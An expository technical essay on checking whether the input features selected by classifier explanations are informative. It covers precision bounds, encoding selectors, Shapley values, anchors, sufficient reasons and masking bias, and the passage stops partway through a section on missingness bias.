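# Guarantees that selected features are informative, without a model of the data distribution

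## What a selected part of an input can say about its class

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into boats and islands, or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Feature attribution methods explain a classifier's decision about a particular input by selecting a part of that input, perhaps a few dozen pixels or two sentences of a review, as the basis for the decision. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) cites one study that used such explanations to discover a new class of antibiotics, and another that used them to show that programs for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays can depend on signals unrelated to physiology.

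Anyone who relies on an explanation of this kind needs a way to check that the highlighted part is informative. Looking at it works only where people already know which parts of an input matter. The classifier's accuracy doesn't help either. Letitia Parcalabescu, who works at the company Aleph Alpha on language models that answer questions from documents, says of that field that a good benchmark score does not show where an answer came from. Another test, which needs no expert, is to hide everything except the highlighted part, train a second classifier on such parts alone, and count how often it gets the class right. But this classifier can score perfectly even when the highlighted parts are worthless, for reasons that take a few definitions to explain.

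### Features, selectors and precision

A *feature* is a part of an input together with its values, such as a set of pixels and their brightness. Position matters because the same value can mean different things in different places. In a table of vital signs, as Puli and colleagues note, a heart rate of 110 can occur in a healthy patient, while a temperature of 110°F is almost always fatal. A *selector* is a function that picks, for each input, one feature that the input contains. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) considers two classes and assumes that every input belongs to exactly one of them.

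The *precision* of a feature is the fraction of inputs containing it that have the same class as the input it came from. Suppose a collection has 500 photographs of boats and 500 of islands, and a white triangle on blue appears in 45 of the boat photographs and 5 of the island photographs. The triangle's precision is 45/50, or 0.9, if a selector picks it from a boat photograph, but 5/50, or 0.1, if the selector picks it from an island photograph.

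*Average precision* belongs to a selector. It is the precision of the selector's features, averaged over inputs:

$$\Pr(M) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{x}[\,c(x) = c(y) \mid M(y) \subseteq x\,]\,\big]$$

Here $c$ gives the class of an input. We draw an input $y$, let the selector $M$ pick a feature from it, and find the share of all inputs $x$ with that feature that have the same class as $y$. This share is the feature's precision, and the formula averages it over the draws of $y$. A selector that finds features of precision 0.9 in half of the inputs and 0.7 in the other half has an average precision of 0.8.

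A high average precision limits how many inputs can have a feature with low precision. Wäldchen and colleagues derive this limit by applying Markov's inequality, which bounds how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its mean, to the shortfall from perfect precision. If the average precision is $\Pr(M)$, then precision is above $1-\delta$ for all but at most a share $(1-\Pr(M))/\delta$ of inputs. With an average of 0.98 and $\delta = 0.1$, at least 80% of inputs get a feature with precision above 0.9. With an average of 0.8, the bound guarantees nothing at that level, because the formula gives a maximum share of exceptions of 200%.

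### From precision to bits

Entropy measures uncertainty, in bits. Before anyone looks at a photograph from the evenly split collection, its class is a coin toss, which has an entropy of 1 bit. In a collection with 90% islands the entropy would be 0.47 bits, and in a collection of nothing but islands it would be zero. For two classes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the formula is the *binary entropy*:

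$$H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Its graph is an arch, with a height of 1 at $p = 0.5$ and zero at both ends.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An observer who learns that a photograph contains the white triangle can put the chance of a boat at 0.9. The entropy of the class falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the triangle provides 0.53 bits of information about the class.

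The same calculation works for any feature when there are two classes. The uncertainty that remains once a feature is known to be present equals $H_b$ of its precision, and it makes no difference which class the feature came from, since $H_b(0.9)$ and $H_b(0.1)$ are equal. For a whole selector, the remaining uncertainty is the average of these values over its features. To compute that average exactly one would need the precision of every feature. The average precision is enough for a bound, because the binary entropy is concave (the arch bulges upwards), and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function never exceeds the function of the average. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most $H_b(\Pr(M))$, and

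$$\text{average information} \;\geq\; H(\text{class}) - H_b(\Pr(M))$$

With two balanced classes, the right-hand side is $1 - H_b(\Pr(M))$, so an average precision of 0.8 guarantees 0.28 bits, 0.9 guarantees 0.53 and 0.98 guarantees 0.86. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the same inequality to language models, and its worked example also gives 0.28 bits.

The bound is loose when precision varies, because it depends only on the average precision. If all of a selector's features have precision 0.8, they provide 0.28 bits, which equals the bound. If half have precision 1 and the other half 0.6, the average precision is still 0.8 and the bound is still 0.28 bits, but the features provide 0.51 bits on average.

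The same drop in average precision also loses more bits when precision is close to 1. A fall from 1 to 0.98 loses 0.14 bits, whereas a fall from 0.8 to 0.78 loses about 0.04. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore state their theorems in terms of precision and convert to bits only at the end.

In practice the average precision is itself unknown, and the most that a method can offer is a lower bound on it. Such a bound is useful only above one half. Knowing that the average precision is at least 0.8 rules out everything closer to the top of the arch, so 0.8 can go straight into the formula. Knowing that it is at least 0.3 leaves 0.5 open, where the guaranteed information is zero. (An average precision of exactly 0.3 would be worth something, since features that reliably point to the wrong class are informative too. A lower bound of 0.3 cannot establish that.)

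When the classes are unequal, average precision must be even higher to guarantee that the selected features are informative. If 90% of inputs are islands, the class has only 0.47 bits of entropy, and an average precision of 0.9 gives no such guarantee. A selector that picks an empty feature, which every input contains, already reaches an average precision of 0.82, because its precision is 0.9 on the islands and 0.1 on the boats.

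### Boats, islands and a selector that cheats

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the problem with testing highlighted parts by prediction. In their example, photographs show either boats or islands, and sea and sky are equally common in both classes. A selector picks a patch of sea whenever the photograph shows a boat and a patch of sky whenever it shows an island. A second classifier trained only on these patches learns that sea means boat and sky means island, and is always right.

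Turan quantifies this example in *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability*. Among the masked photographs, where only the selected patch is visible, the probability of a boat given sea is 1, and the patch carries 1 bit of information about the class. Among the original photographs, that probability is 0.5, and the presence of sea carries 0 bits. The selector worked out the class from the rest of the photograph and encoded it in its choice of patch.

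This is *encoding*, and it does not raise average precision. Every feature the selector picks has a precision of 0.5, so the average is 0.5 and the inequality guarantees $1 - H_b(0.5) = 0$ bits, which is correct.

Puli and colleagues formalize the distinction. A person who receives an explanation learns that the input has certain values in certain positions, and that the selector chose those positions. A selector encodes if, for some share of inputs, the second fact still changes the class probabilities once the first is known. For the patch of sea, the probability of a boat is 0.5 given the values alone, and 1 given also that the selector chose them. The paper measures encoding by the information about the class that the choice adds to the values. This is one bit for boats and islands, and it is zero exactly when a selector does not encode. A selector that always picks the same positions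 cannot encode, because its choice is already known.

In their medical version, a selector shows a patient's height when all the data together point to pneumonia, and the patient's hair colour when they point to a common cold. Anyone who knows this rule can diagnose from the explanations as well as from the complete record. Jethani and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that when the classes contain no noise, a selector can encode the class even if it picks at most one feature per input.

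The definition also covers selectors that encode while picking relevant features. Puli and colleagues give an example with three fair coin tosses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The class equals $a$ with probability 0.9 when $c$ is 1, and equals $b$ with probability 0.9 when $c$ is 0. The selector shows $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ otherwise. Someone who knows only the value of $a$ can name the class with probability 0.7, because half of the time $a$ has no bearing on it. Someone who also knows that the selector chose $a$ can name it with probability 0.9. The value alone gives 0.12 bits of information about the class, while the value and the choice together give 0.53. More than three quarters of the information therefore comes from the choice, even though $a$ is a reasonable feature to show. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) distinguishes label leakage, where the choice carries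 information about the class, from feature leakage, where it carries information about hidden values. In the coin example, showing $a$ reveals that the hidden value $c$ is 1.

### Which quantity a method measures

"Informativeness" can refer to two quantities, which can differ by a full bit. The first is the information about the class in the selector's message, which consists of the selected values and the choice to select them. The second is the information about the class in the fact alone that an input contains the feature.

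Any method that trains a predictor on a selector's output and reports the predictor's performance measures how informative the message is. Learning to Explain does this and derives a mutual-information bound from the predictor. Precision measures how informative the presence of the selected part is, and the Merlin-Arthur classifier bounds average precision using two error rates. Shapley values and anchors also concern presence, but their results depend on how one fills in the hidden part of the input.

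Some scoring methods fit neither description neatly. ROAR hides the selected part and tests how well a model can predict the class from what is left. Puli and colleagues prove that it gives its best possible score to the encoding selector in the coin example, because the other two coins reveal nothing about the class once the relevant coin is hidden. EVAL-X is a measure of presence that scores the selected values by the probability of the true class given those values alone. If nothing limits what a selector may pick, the selectors with the highest EVAL-X score do not encode. Under a limit of one coin per input, however, the encoding selector scores higher than one that always shows $c$, which is useless for prediction on its own. A measure of presence therefore does not reward encoding itself, but it may not detect a selector that encodes and also shows something useful.

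The message is the relevant quantity when the only aim is to compress an input for a second program that knows the code. But a doctor or an auditor who reads an explanation assumes that the highlighted part itself bears on the class, so presence is the relevant quantity for them.

### A different mutual information from the textbook's

The Merlin-Arthur papers use the term "mutual information" in a nonstandard sense. Wäldchen and colleagues take the entropy of the class, subtract the entropy that remains once a feature is known to be present, and average the difference over the features that the selector picks. The textbook definition treats presence as a variable with two values, present and absent, and averages over both according to how often each occurs.

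The gap is large for rare features. The white triangle occurs in 50 of 1,000 photographs, and its presence lowers the entropy of the class by 0.53 bits. Its absence, in the other 950, lowers the entropy by about 0.001 bits. The textbook mutual information between the class and the present-or-absent variable is therefore only about 0.03 bits. Both figures are correct, but the larger one fits the use better because a person looking at an explanation already knows that the feature is there. Comparing it with a mutual information from elsewhere requires checking the definition first.

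The textbook quantity can never be negative, but the entropy drop for a single feature can. Suppose that 90% of inputs are islands, the rest are boats, and a feature occurs in equal numbers of each. Its presence is evidence for a boat, since it raises the chance of one from 10% to 50%, yet the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, a paper on how nerve cells represent stimuli, describes the same effect, in which weak evidence of a rare stimulus raises uncertainty while moving the estimate closer to the truth. *Novel Brain Complexity Measures Based on Information Theory* uses an alternative from DeWeese and Meister called surprise, which measures how far an observation shifts the probabilities and is never negative. In the example above, surprise is 0.74 bits. With two balanced classes, surprise and the entropy drop are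 equal, which is a good reason to keep the classes balanced when reporting bits.

### Why counting does not work

Precision is a proportion. For small features in very simple data, such as images of handwritten digits, it can be measured by finding every input in the dataset that contains the feature and counting how many belong to the right class. In more complex data, a feature large enough to indicate the class will probably occur only once, so counting fails. Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that their method would be unnecessary if counting worked in general.

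Twenty pixels with 256 levels of brightness each can take more than $10^{48}$ combinations of values. Only a tiny fraction of these occur in real photographs, but no dataset comes close to covering even that fraction. Turan describes this problem as the curse of dimensionality. As the number of measurements in an input grows, the data become so sparse that almost no two inputs match.

A feature that occurs in only one input has a counted precision of 1, whether or not it is informative, because the only input that contains it is the one it came from. For example, the exact pixels of a patch of sea may occur in only one photograph, which shows a boat. The patch then has a counted precision of 1, although its true precision is about 0.5. Leaving the original photograph out of the count doesn't help, because no matches remain.

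A few matches are not enough to show that an individual feature has high precision. If five further inputs contain the feature and all five belong to the right class, a standard 95% confidence bound puts its precision only above 0.55, and a precision of 0.55 gives less than 0.01 bits of information about the class. Establishing a precision of 0.9 takes 29 such matches. Estimating the average precision over a selector's features takes fewer matches per feature, because errors for single features cancel out, and one independent match for each would be enough. But large features typically have no matches, and an average over only the features with matches would describe the small and common ones.

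Counting approximate matches, such as every patch that looks like sea, requires somebody to decide which differences matter, and that decision is already a model of the data. The count lacks the *conditional distribution*, which describes how the hidden part of an input varies, given the part that is shown. With it, one could generate any number of inputs containing the feature and measure the precision on them. Nobody knows this distribution for photographs or text. Generative models can approximate it, but Wäldchen and colleagues know of no approach that bounds how good the approximation is, so a precision computed this way is only as reliable as the generative model used.

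## Shapley values and anchors: explanations that depend on how hidden inputs are filled in

Shapley values and anchors, two widely used kinds of explanation, make up for the shortage of matching inputs by generating them. Both methods keep the shown part of an input, fill in the hidden part, and run the classifier on the result, repeating this as many times as necessary. The explanation therefore depends on the rule used to fill in the hidden part. When the parts of an input are correlated, a part can matter under one reasonable rule and not matter at all under another.

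### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed his formula in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. To explain a classifier, we treat the $n$ entries of an input (its pixels, or the columns of a table) as the members, and the classifier's output, such as the probability of a boat, as the earnings. Let $v(S)$ be the expected output when only the entries in the set $S$ are visible. The Shapley value of entry $i$ is

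$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all entries. Imagine revealing the entries one at a time in random order, and noting how much the expected output changes when entry $i$ appears. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the entries in $S$ come before $i$.

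Shapley values add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output. Entries that contribute equally to every set get equal values, and an entry that never changes $v$ gets zero. Aas, Jullum and Løland note in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) that this is the only division that has these properties and is also additive when two games are combined. Calculating the values exactly requires $v$ for all $2^n$ subsets, which becomes intractable beyond about ten entries, so the popular program Kernel SHAP uses a sample of subsets.

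None of these properties determines $v$ itself. A model trained on complete inputs has no output for an incomplete one, so somebody has to choose what goes into the hidden entries. There are two main candidates:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Conditional filling-in, on the left, averages the model's output over real inputs that contain the shown values. Independent filling-in, on the right, keeps the shown values and copies the hidden ones from randomly drawn inputs, whether or not the two fit together.

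Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a small example in which the two rules disagree. An input consists of two fair bits that are always equal, so only (0,0) and (1,1) occur. The model returns the first bit and ignores the second. For the input (1,1), the expected outputs are:

| Visible entries | Conditional filling-in | Independent filling-in |
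|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| first | 1 | 1 |
| second | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when the second bit is visible alone. Conditional filling-in then sets the first bit to 1 as well, while independent filling-in sets it to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Under conditional filling-in, whichever bit is revealed first raises the expected output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each bit's Shapley value, averaged over the two possible orders, is 0.25. Under independent filling-in, the first bit adds 0.5 in either order and the second adds nothing, so the values are 0.5 and 0.

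### What the model uses and what the data reveal

Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional answer a mistake because it gives half the credit to a bit that doesn't affect the model's output. The answer is still consistent with the rule that an entry without influence gets zero, because the rule applies to $v$, and conditional filling-in makes $v$ depend on the second bit even though the model's output does not.

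Their argument for independent draws is causal. A program's inputs cause its output, and explaining the output means asking what would happen if someone set certain inputs by hand and left the others alone. Setting the first bit by hand does not change the second. Seeing that the first bit is 1 does give an observer information about the second, but only because of where the data came from. The hidden entries should therefore follow their usual joint distribution, which preserves their correlations with one another but not with the shown entries. This calculation requires no knowledge of how the quantities influence each other in the outside world.

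The argument is strongest when somebody wants to change a decision. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes an experiment with a model that predicts loan defaults. Changing applicants' data in the order suggested by independent filling-in lowered the predicted odds of default far more than following the conditional ranking, which can give credit to entries that the model never reads and that an applicant gains nothing by changing.

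Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue against filling in hidden inputs independently of the visible ones. Doing so combines pieces of different inputs, and for images of handwritten digits the result usually doesn't look like a digit. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its output on them can be arbitrary, and the explanation averages over these outputs.

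They test this on 10,000 artificial data points with 20 entries each. In 99% of the points, all 20 entries are noisy readings of one hidden bit. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five entries are readings of the opposite bit. A model learned to detect the outliers with perfect accuracy, and a correct explanation of an outlier must rank those five entries highest. Independent filling-in ranked them incorrectly for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional filling-in made far fewer errors. Independent filling-in did worse because it splices readings of 0 with readings of 1, which turns ordinary points into outliers.

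Anyone who controls a model can exploit its behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide the model's use of a feature. Frye and colleagues hid the use of sex this way in a model of census incomes.

Aas and colleagues also want conditional draws, and measure how much the choice matters. In a simulation with ten correlated entries, Kernel SHAP, which draws independently, had an average error of 1.182, compared with 0.199 for their best conditional estimator. In a model of mortgage defaults, the same group of account statistics raised one customer's predicted risk more than any other group according to one method, and lowered it the most according to the other.

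Neither side's accuracy tests can settle the dispute. Aas and colleagues define the true Shapley values as the conditional ones, so their errors measure the distance to a target that Janzing and colleagues reject. Janzing and colleagues test on linear models and define an entry's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Independent filling-in gives exactly this value for a linear model, so it was almost certain to score well.

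Independent filling-in suits someone who wants to know which inputs a program reads, while finding out whether a feature's presence is informative about the class requires conditional filling-in. Frye and colleagues show that if a model outputs the true class probabilities, then $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ is the probability of the class given the visible entries. When the classes contain no noise, this is the precision of the feature, and a conditional Shapley value is an average of changes in precision. They checked the connection on survey data, predicting LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten entries, and the gains in accuracy from adding an entry agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single model.

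In the example of the equal bits, the second bit has a precision of 1, so the value of zero it gets from independent filling-in is too low. The conditional value of 0.25 does not measure how informative the bit is either, because it depends on how many copies share the credit. If the input consisted of ten identical bits, each would get 0.05, although any one of them would still determine the output.

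### SAGE and mutual information

A similar problem appears when Shapley values are used to divide information. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduces SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which applies the Shapley formula to a model's performance over a whole dataset instead of its output for one input. In SAGE, $v(S)$ is the predictive power of the entries in $S$, or how much they reduce the model's average loss compared with always giving the average prediction.

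This predictive power equals mutual information under three conditions. The loss must be cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right class. The model must output the true class probabilities. And the hidden entries must come from the conditional distribution. The average loss with no entries visible is then the entropy of the class, $H(Y)$, and the average loss with $S$ visible is the entropy that remains, $H(Y \mid X_S)$. The difference between them is the mutual information

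$$v(S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S) = I(Y; X_S)$$

With base-2 logarithms, this is in bits and equals the average information provided by a selector that shows the same positions $S$ for every input. Such a selector cannot encode information about the input in its choice of positions, so under these conditions $v(S)$ is a sound measure of what the shown entries reveal.

The SAGE values of the individual entries are harder to interpret, because an entry that determines the class by itself can get the same score as one that is useless by itself. If the class is the common value of the two equal bits, they provide 1 bit of information together, and SAGE gives 0.5 to each, although either one alone provides all of it. If the two bits are instead independent coin tosses and the class depends on whether they differ, each toss alone provides no information and both together provide 1 bit, so SAGE again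 gives 0.5 to each.

Covert and colleagues' own experiments show that the sum of a subset's scores can be a weak guide to how well a model performs with that subset. They retrained models on thousands of subsets of entries and correlated each model's performance with the sum of the SAGE values in its subset. The correlation was 0.99 for bank marketing data with 16 columns. It was 0.49 for handwritten digits with 784 pixels, although no competing method did better.

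In practice, SAGE also fails to meet the conditions for mutual information. Conditional sampling is difficult, so Covert and colleagues fill in hidden entries independently of the visible ones. They acknowledge that this breaks the link to mutual information even for a perfect model, and they encourage others to find ways to avoid the approximation.

### Estimating what is hidden

For small tables, ordinary statistics can approximate the conditional distribution. Aas and colleagues fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to all the entries together, or a more flexible version that keeps the observed distribution of each entry. They also weight the training examples by how closely they resemble the input in the visible entries. This weighting is a form of approximate counting, and it gets worse as more entries become visible. Their most successful combination uses the weighting for up to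 three visible entries and a Gaussian for more.

Frye and colleagues propose two estimators for larger inputs. The first uses a generative model. An encoder network compresses a complete input into a few numbers, and a decoder network reconstructs an input from them. A second encoder takes only the visible entries and is trained to predict the numbers the first encoder would produce from the complete input. To fill in an incomplete input, one draws a set of numbers from the second encoder and passes it to the decoder. The estimate of $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ is the classifier's average output over many such completions. The same generative model can be used for every classifier trained on the same kind of data.

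The second estimator generates no inputs at all. It is a surrogate, a new network $g$ that learns to predict the classifier's output from masked inputs by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,(f(x) - g(x_S))^2\,\big]$$

over random inputs and random subsets $S$. Many different inputs contain the same visible part, and the surrogate must give them all the same answer. The answer with the smallest expected squared error is their mean output, which is exactly $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$. The surrogate thus learns the average directly, without modelling how hidden pixels are distributed. And because the subsets are random, they carry no information about the class, so the surrogate cannot pick up a code of the kind that a selector might use.

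Frye and colleagues mark hidden entries with the value −1, which never occurs in their data. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) sets them to zero instead and gives the network a list of the hidden entries, so it can distinguish real zeros from missing values.

The surrogate had the lowest error on all four datasets Frye and colleagues tried. On the drug survey, the mean squared error was 0.0634 for independent filling-in, 0.0536 for the generative model and 0.0441 for the surrogate. On handwritten digits, the errors were 0.0448, 0.0257 and 0.0121, in the same order.

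These errors have two components: an unavoidable one, because the visible entries do not fully determine the classifier's output, and the squared distance between the estimate and the true $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$. The drug survey has only ten yes-or-no answers, so it contains real matches, and Frye and colleagues could calculate the unavoidable component, which was 0.0436. That leaves only 0.0005 for the surrogate, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02 in the output probability. For the digits, the unavoidable component is unknown, but the surrogate's typical error is at most 0.11, the value it would have if that component were zero.

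That upper bound applies only to an average over random subsets and classes, and the surrogate has no guarantee for any particular feature. But selectors do not choose features at random. A selector that searches for the features with the highest estimated precision will tend to find those whose precision the surrogate overestimates.

### A cat made of nothing and a ship that is always at sea

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong when the filled-in pixels are too weakly or too strongly correlated. In their first example, the input is an entirely black image. A selector picks a set of pixels in the shape of a cat, and random noise fills the rest. This produces a black cat on a speckled background, which the classifier labels as a cat. The selected pixels are all black, so the cat comes only from the outline of the selection. Realistic filling-in would probably have made the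 surroundings black too, and the outline would have disappeared. Methods that search for a small set of pixels with a high score under random noise can produce such artefacts, and they cite a study in which this happened.

In the second example, a classifier recognizes ships by the water around them. An explanation shows only the ship, and a generative model fills in the rest. Ships in the training data are always on water, so the generator adds water and the classifier gives the right answer. The ship then appears to be the basis of the decision, which hides the classifier's fault. Similarly, if photographs of horses in a dataset often carry a source tag, the generator may add the tag to any horse, and a classifier that relies only on the tag will seem to recognize horses.

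A better generator would not help. If every ship in the data is on water, repainting the water is correct conditional filling-in, and the ship has high precision in that dataset. Likewise, in the equal-bits example, conditional filling-in gives credit to a bit that the model ignores. The explanation misleads a reader who takes it as evidence of what the classifier uses, and it fails when the image shows a ship in dry dock.

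### Anchors

A Shapley value does not state how reliably a feature goes with a class. Anchors do, and they come with an explicit confidence level. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced the method in 2018. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, such as "education is at most high school", and that nearly always leads to the same prediction. Its precision is the probability that the model $f$ gives a new input $z$ the same label as the original input $x$, when $z$ comes from a chosen sampling distribution $\mathcal{D}$ restricted to inputs that satisfy the rule:

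$$\text{prec}(A) = \mathbb{P}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\cdot \mid A)}\big[f(z) = f(x)\big]$$

The coverage of a rule is the probability that a random input satisfies it. *MAnchors* (2025) describes the method's goal as finding the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold $\tau$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The confidence level comes from repeated sampling. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which describes an early version of the method, compares candidate rules with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an observed share is far from the true one. For a single rule chosen in advance, about 600 samples are enough to state with 95% confidence that the true precision is at most 0.05 below the observed one, but a search among many rules needs more samples. The standard program uses the KL-LUCB algorithm, which draws most of its samples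 for the rules that are hardest to tell apart.

The sampler can produce any number of matches, even for large features. But the confidence level covers only the error from taking a finite number of samples, not the difference between the sampling distribution and real data. In the example of the equal bits, the rule that the second bit is 1 has precision 1 if the sampler preserves the correlation and 0.5 if it draws the bits independently. More samples would make either estimate more accurate, but wouldn't reduce the difference between them.

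Users may not know which distribution their guarantee refers to. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), an analysis of anchors for text, notes that the official code samples from a different distribution than the original paper describes. For images, *GANchors* (2019) argues that the original method produces pictures unlike those the model was trained on, and replaces its sampler with a generative model. This makes the samples more realistic but also introduces the problem of the ship and the water.

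With tabular data, sampling can be avoided altogether. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) describes an anchor as a box that allows a range of values for each entry, and defines its precision over the data distribution. Averaged over inputs, this is a selector's average precision, except that it compares the model's labels instead of the true classes. A box such as "aged 30 to 40 and employed" may contain hundreds of real people, so its precision can be estimated by counting, which does not work for exact pixel values.

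An anchor explains the label a model assigns, which may differ from the true class. A rule may have a precision of 1 because the model makes the same mistake on every input the rule applies to. An anchor is therefore informative about the class only to the extent that the model is right on those inputs.

### Guarantees that hold for every way of filling in

One kind of explanation needs no sampling distribution. A *sufficient reason* is a set of entries $S$ that fixes the prediction whatever the other entries contain. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, write the condition as

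$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } z$$

where the entries in $S$ come from $x$ and the rest from any possible input $z$. If this holds, the precision with respect to the model's labels is 1 under every distribution, including the unknown true one.

*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) applies a similar idea to text. It searches for the smallest set of words that keeps the prediction the same under every permitted replacement of the other words. The method can also extend an anchor, which has no such guarantee, by adding the fewest words needed to make it robust.

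Explanations with this guarantee tend to be large because it covers even inputs that never occur. The water in a photograph might determine the classifier's answer for every real image, but it is not a sufficient reason if some pattern of static in the remaining pixels changes that answer. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) give the example of a loan approval. A strict explanation might need six conditions, including income, debt, account age and citizenship. Income and debt alone might leave a 2% chance that an applicant who matches on both gets a different decision. Many people would prefer the shorter explanation. *Probabilistic* explanations can be shorter because they allow a small error, but they once again require a distribution.

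Both kinds are hard to compute. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) summarizes the results for neural networks. Deciding whether a sufficient reason of a given size exists is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard, which makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems and probably harder. When some error is permitted and the distribution is uniform, the problem is $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$-hard, because checking even one candidate involves counting over all the ways to fill in the remaining features.

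Even approximating the smallest explanation is hard in the worst case. For an input with $d$ entries, guaranteeing an explanation within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest is NP-hard for any $\alpha > 0$. Showing the entire input is already within a factor of $d$, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much better factor unless P equals NP. One algorithm from 2021 avoids these results by relaxing the problem further, but Wäldchen and colleagues observe that for images of reasonable size, its guarantee applies only to features that cover the whole image.

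Simpler models are not always easier to explain. Bassan and colleagues study additive models, which score each entry separately and add up the scores. If each entry has only a few possible values, finding a smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time. If the entries are continuous and small neural networks compute the scores, even checking a proposed reason is coNP-hard. Even if the entries are assumed to be independent, computing Shapley values for an additive classifier is #P-complete, which places it among counting problems that many consider harder still.

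### What the guarantees of 2026 cover

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran replace the hard problem with an easier one and bound the resulting loss. They describe an input by yes-or-no entries, coded as +1 and −1, and explain a prediction by a weighted sum of at most $k$ of them. The sum must equal the model's output for that input. They want a low *relevance error*, which is the average error from assuming that other inputs with the same weighted sum get the same output. They instead minimize the *fidelity error*, which is the average squared difference between the weighted sum and the model's output over all sampled inputs, scaled so that a wrong label counts as 1. Ordinary sampling can estimate the fidelity error because it isn't restricted to inputs with the same weighted sum.

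They prove that the relevance error is at most $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times the fidelity error. The parameter $\sigma$ belongs to their sampling distribution, in which the probability of an input falls by a factor of $e^{-\sigma}$ for each entry that differs from the original. This is the same as flipping each entry independently with probability $e^{-\sigma}/(1+e^{-\sigma})$. A sample therefore matches the original on all $k$ chosen entries with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$, and every such sample has the same weighted sum as the original. The two errors are identical on inputs with that sum. The bound follows because the average error over part of the samples is at most the average over all of them divided by the probability of that part.

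For $k = 5$, the factor is 32 under the uniform distribution ($\sigma = 0$) and 1.28 when $\sigma = 3$. The bound is tighter at $\sigma = 3$, but high precision is also less informative there, because each entry flips less than 5% of the time and the samples are nearly copies of the original. For example, if a model returns the first of two bits, its prediction would stay the same in 95% of samples even if the explanation showed neither bit.

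Koriche and Bounia look for a single set $K$ of at most $k$ entries to use for every input. They draw an input $x$ at random, then a second input $z$ that agrees with $x$ on $K$, and define the relevance of $K$ as the probability that the model gives both the same label. This is again the average precision, measured with the model's labels, of a selector that always shows the positions in $K$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their algorithm finds a set whose relevance is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, using only the model's labels on chosen inputs.

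The running time is polynomial in the number of entries and in $(ck/\epsilon)^k$, where $c$ is the largest number of values an entry can have. The running time is manageable for a few entries with few values. For 20 pixels with 256 brightness levels and $\epsilon = 0.1$, $(ck/\epsilon)^k$ exceeds $10^{94}$.

The theorem also requires a product distribution with full support, meaning that the entries are independent and every combination of values can occur. Filling in the hidden entries is then trivial, because the visible ones carry no information about them. The two equal bits violate both requirements. Applying the algorithm to them anyway, with two independent fair bits as the distribution, would give the first bit a relevance of 1 and the second a relevance of 0.5, which is no better than showing nothing. These values are correct for the model, which ignores the second bit, but in the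 real data that bit determines the class.

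## Masked inputs that resemble no real data

Sampling realistic replacements for hidden pixels takes effort, so many methods paint part of a photograph black or grey and run the classifier on the result. If accuracy falls, the hidden pixels may have carried information about the class, or the classifier may have failed because its training included no partly painted photographs. Such a photograph is an *off-distribution* input, unlike anything the data distribution produces.

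Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the drop in accuracy comes from missing information and how much from unfamiliar inputs. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, where it reached an accuracy of 76.68%. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced this to 0.5%. But a new network, trained and tested on photographs with the same kind of masking, reached 63.53%. Missing information can therefore explain at most 13 of the 76 points lost, and the other 63 came from the first network's unfamiliarity with masked photographs.

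### Mazes, crossword puzzles and blocked attention

Masking can skew a classifier's errors toward particular classes. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs, and a ResNet-50 increasingly labelled the results as mazes, crossword puzzles or cartons, even when they removed the least relevant patches first. They call this shift *missingness bias*.

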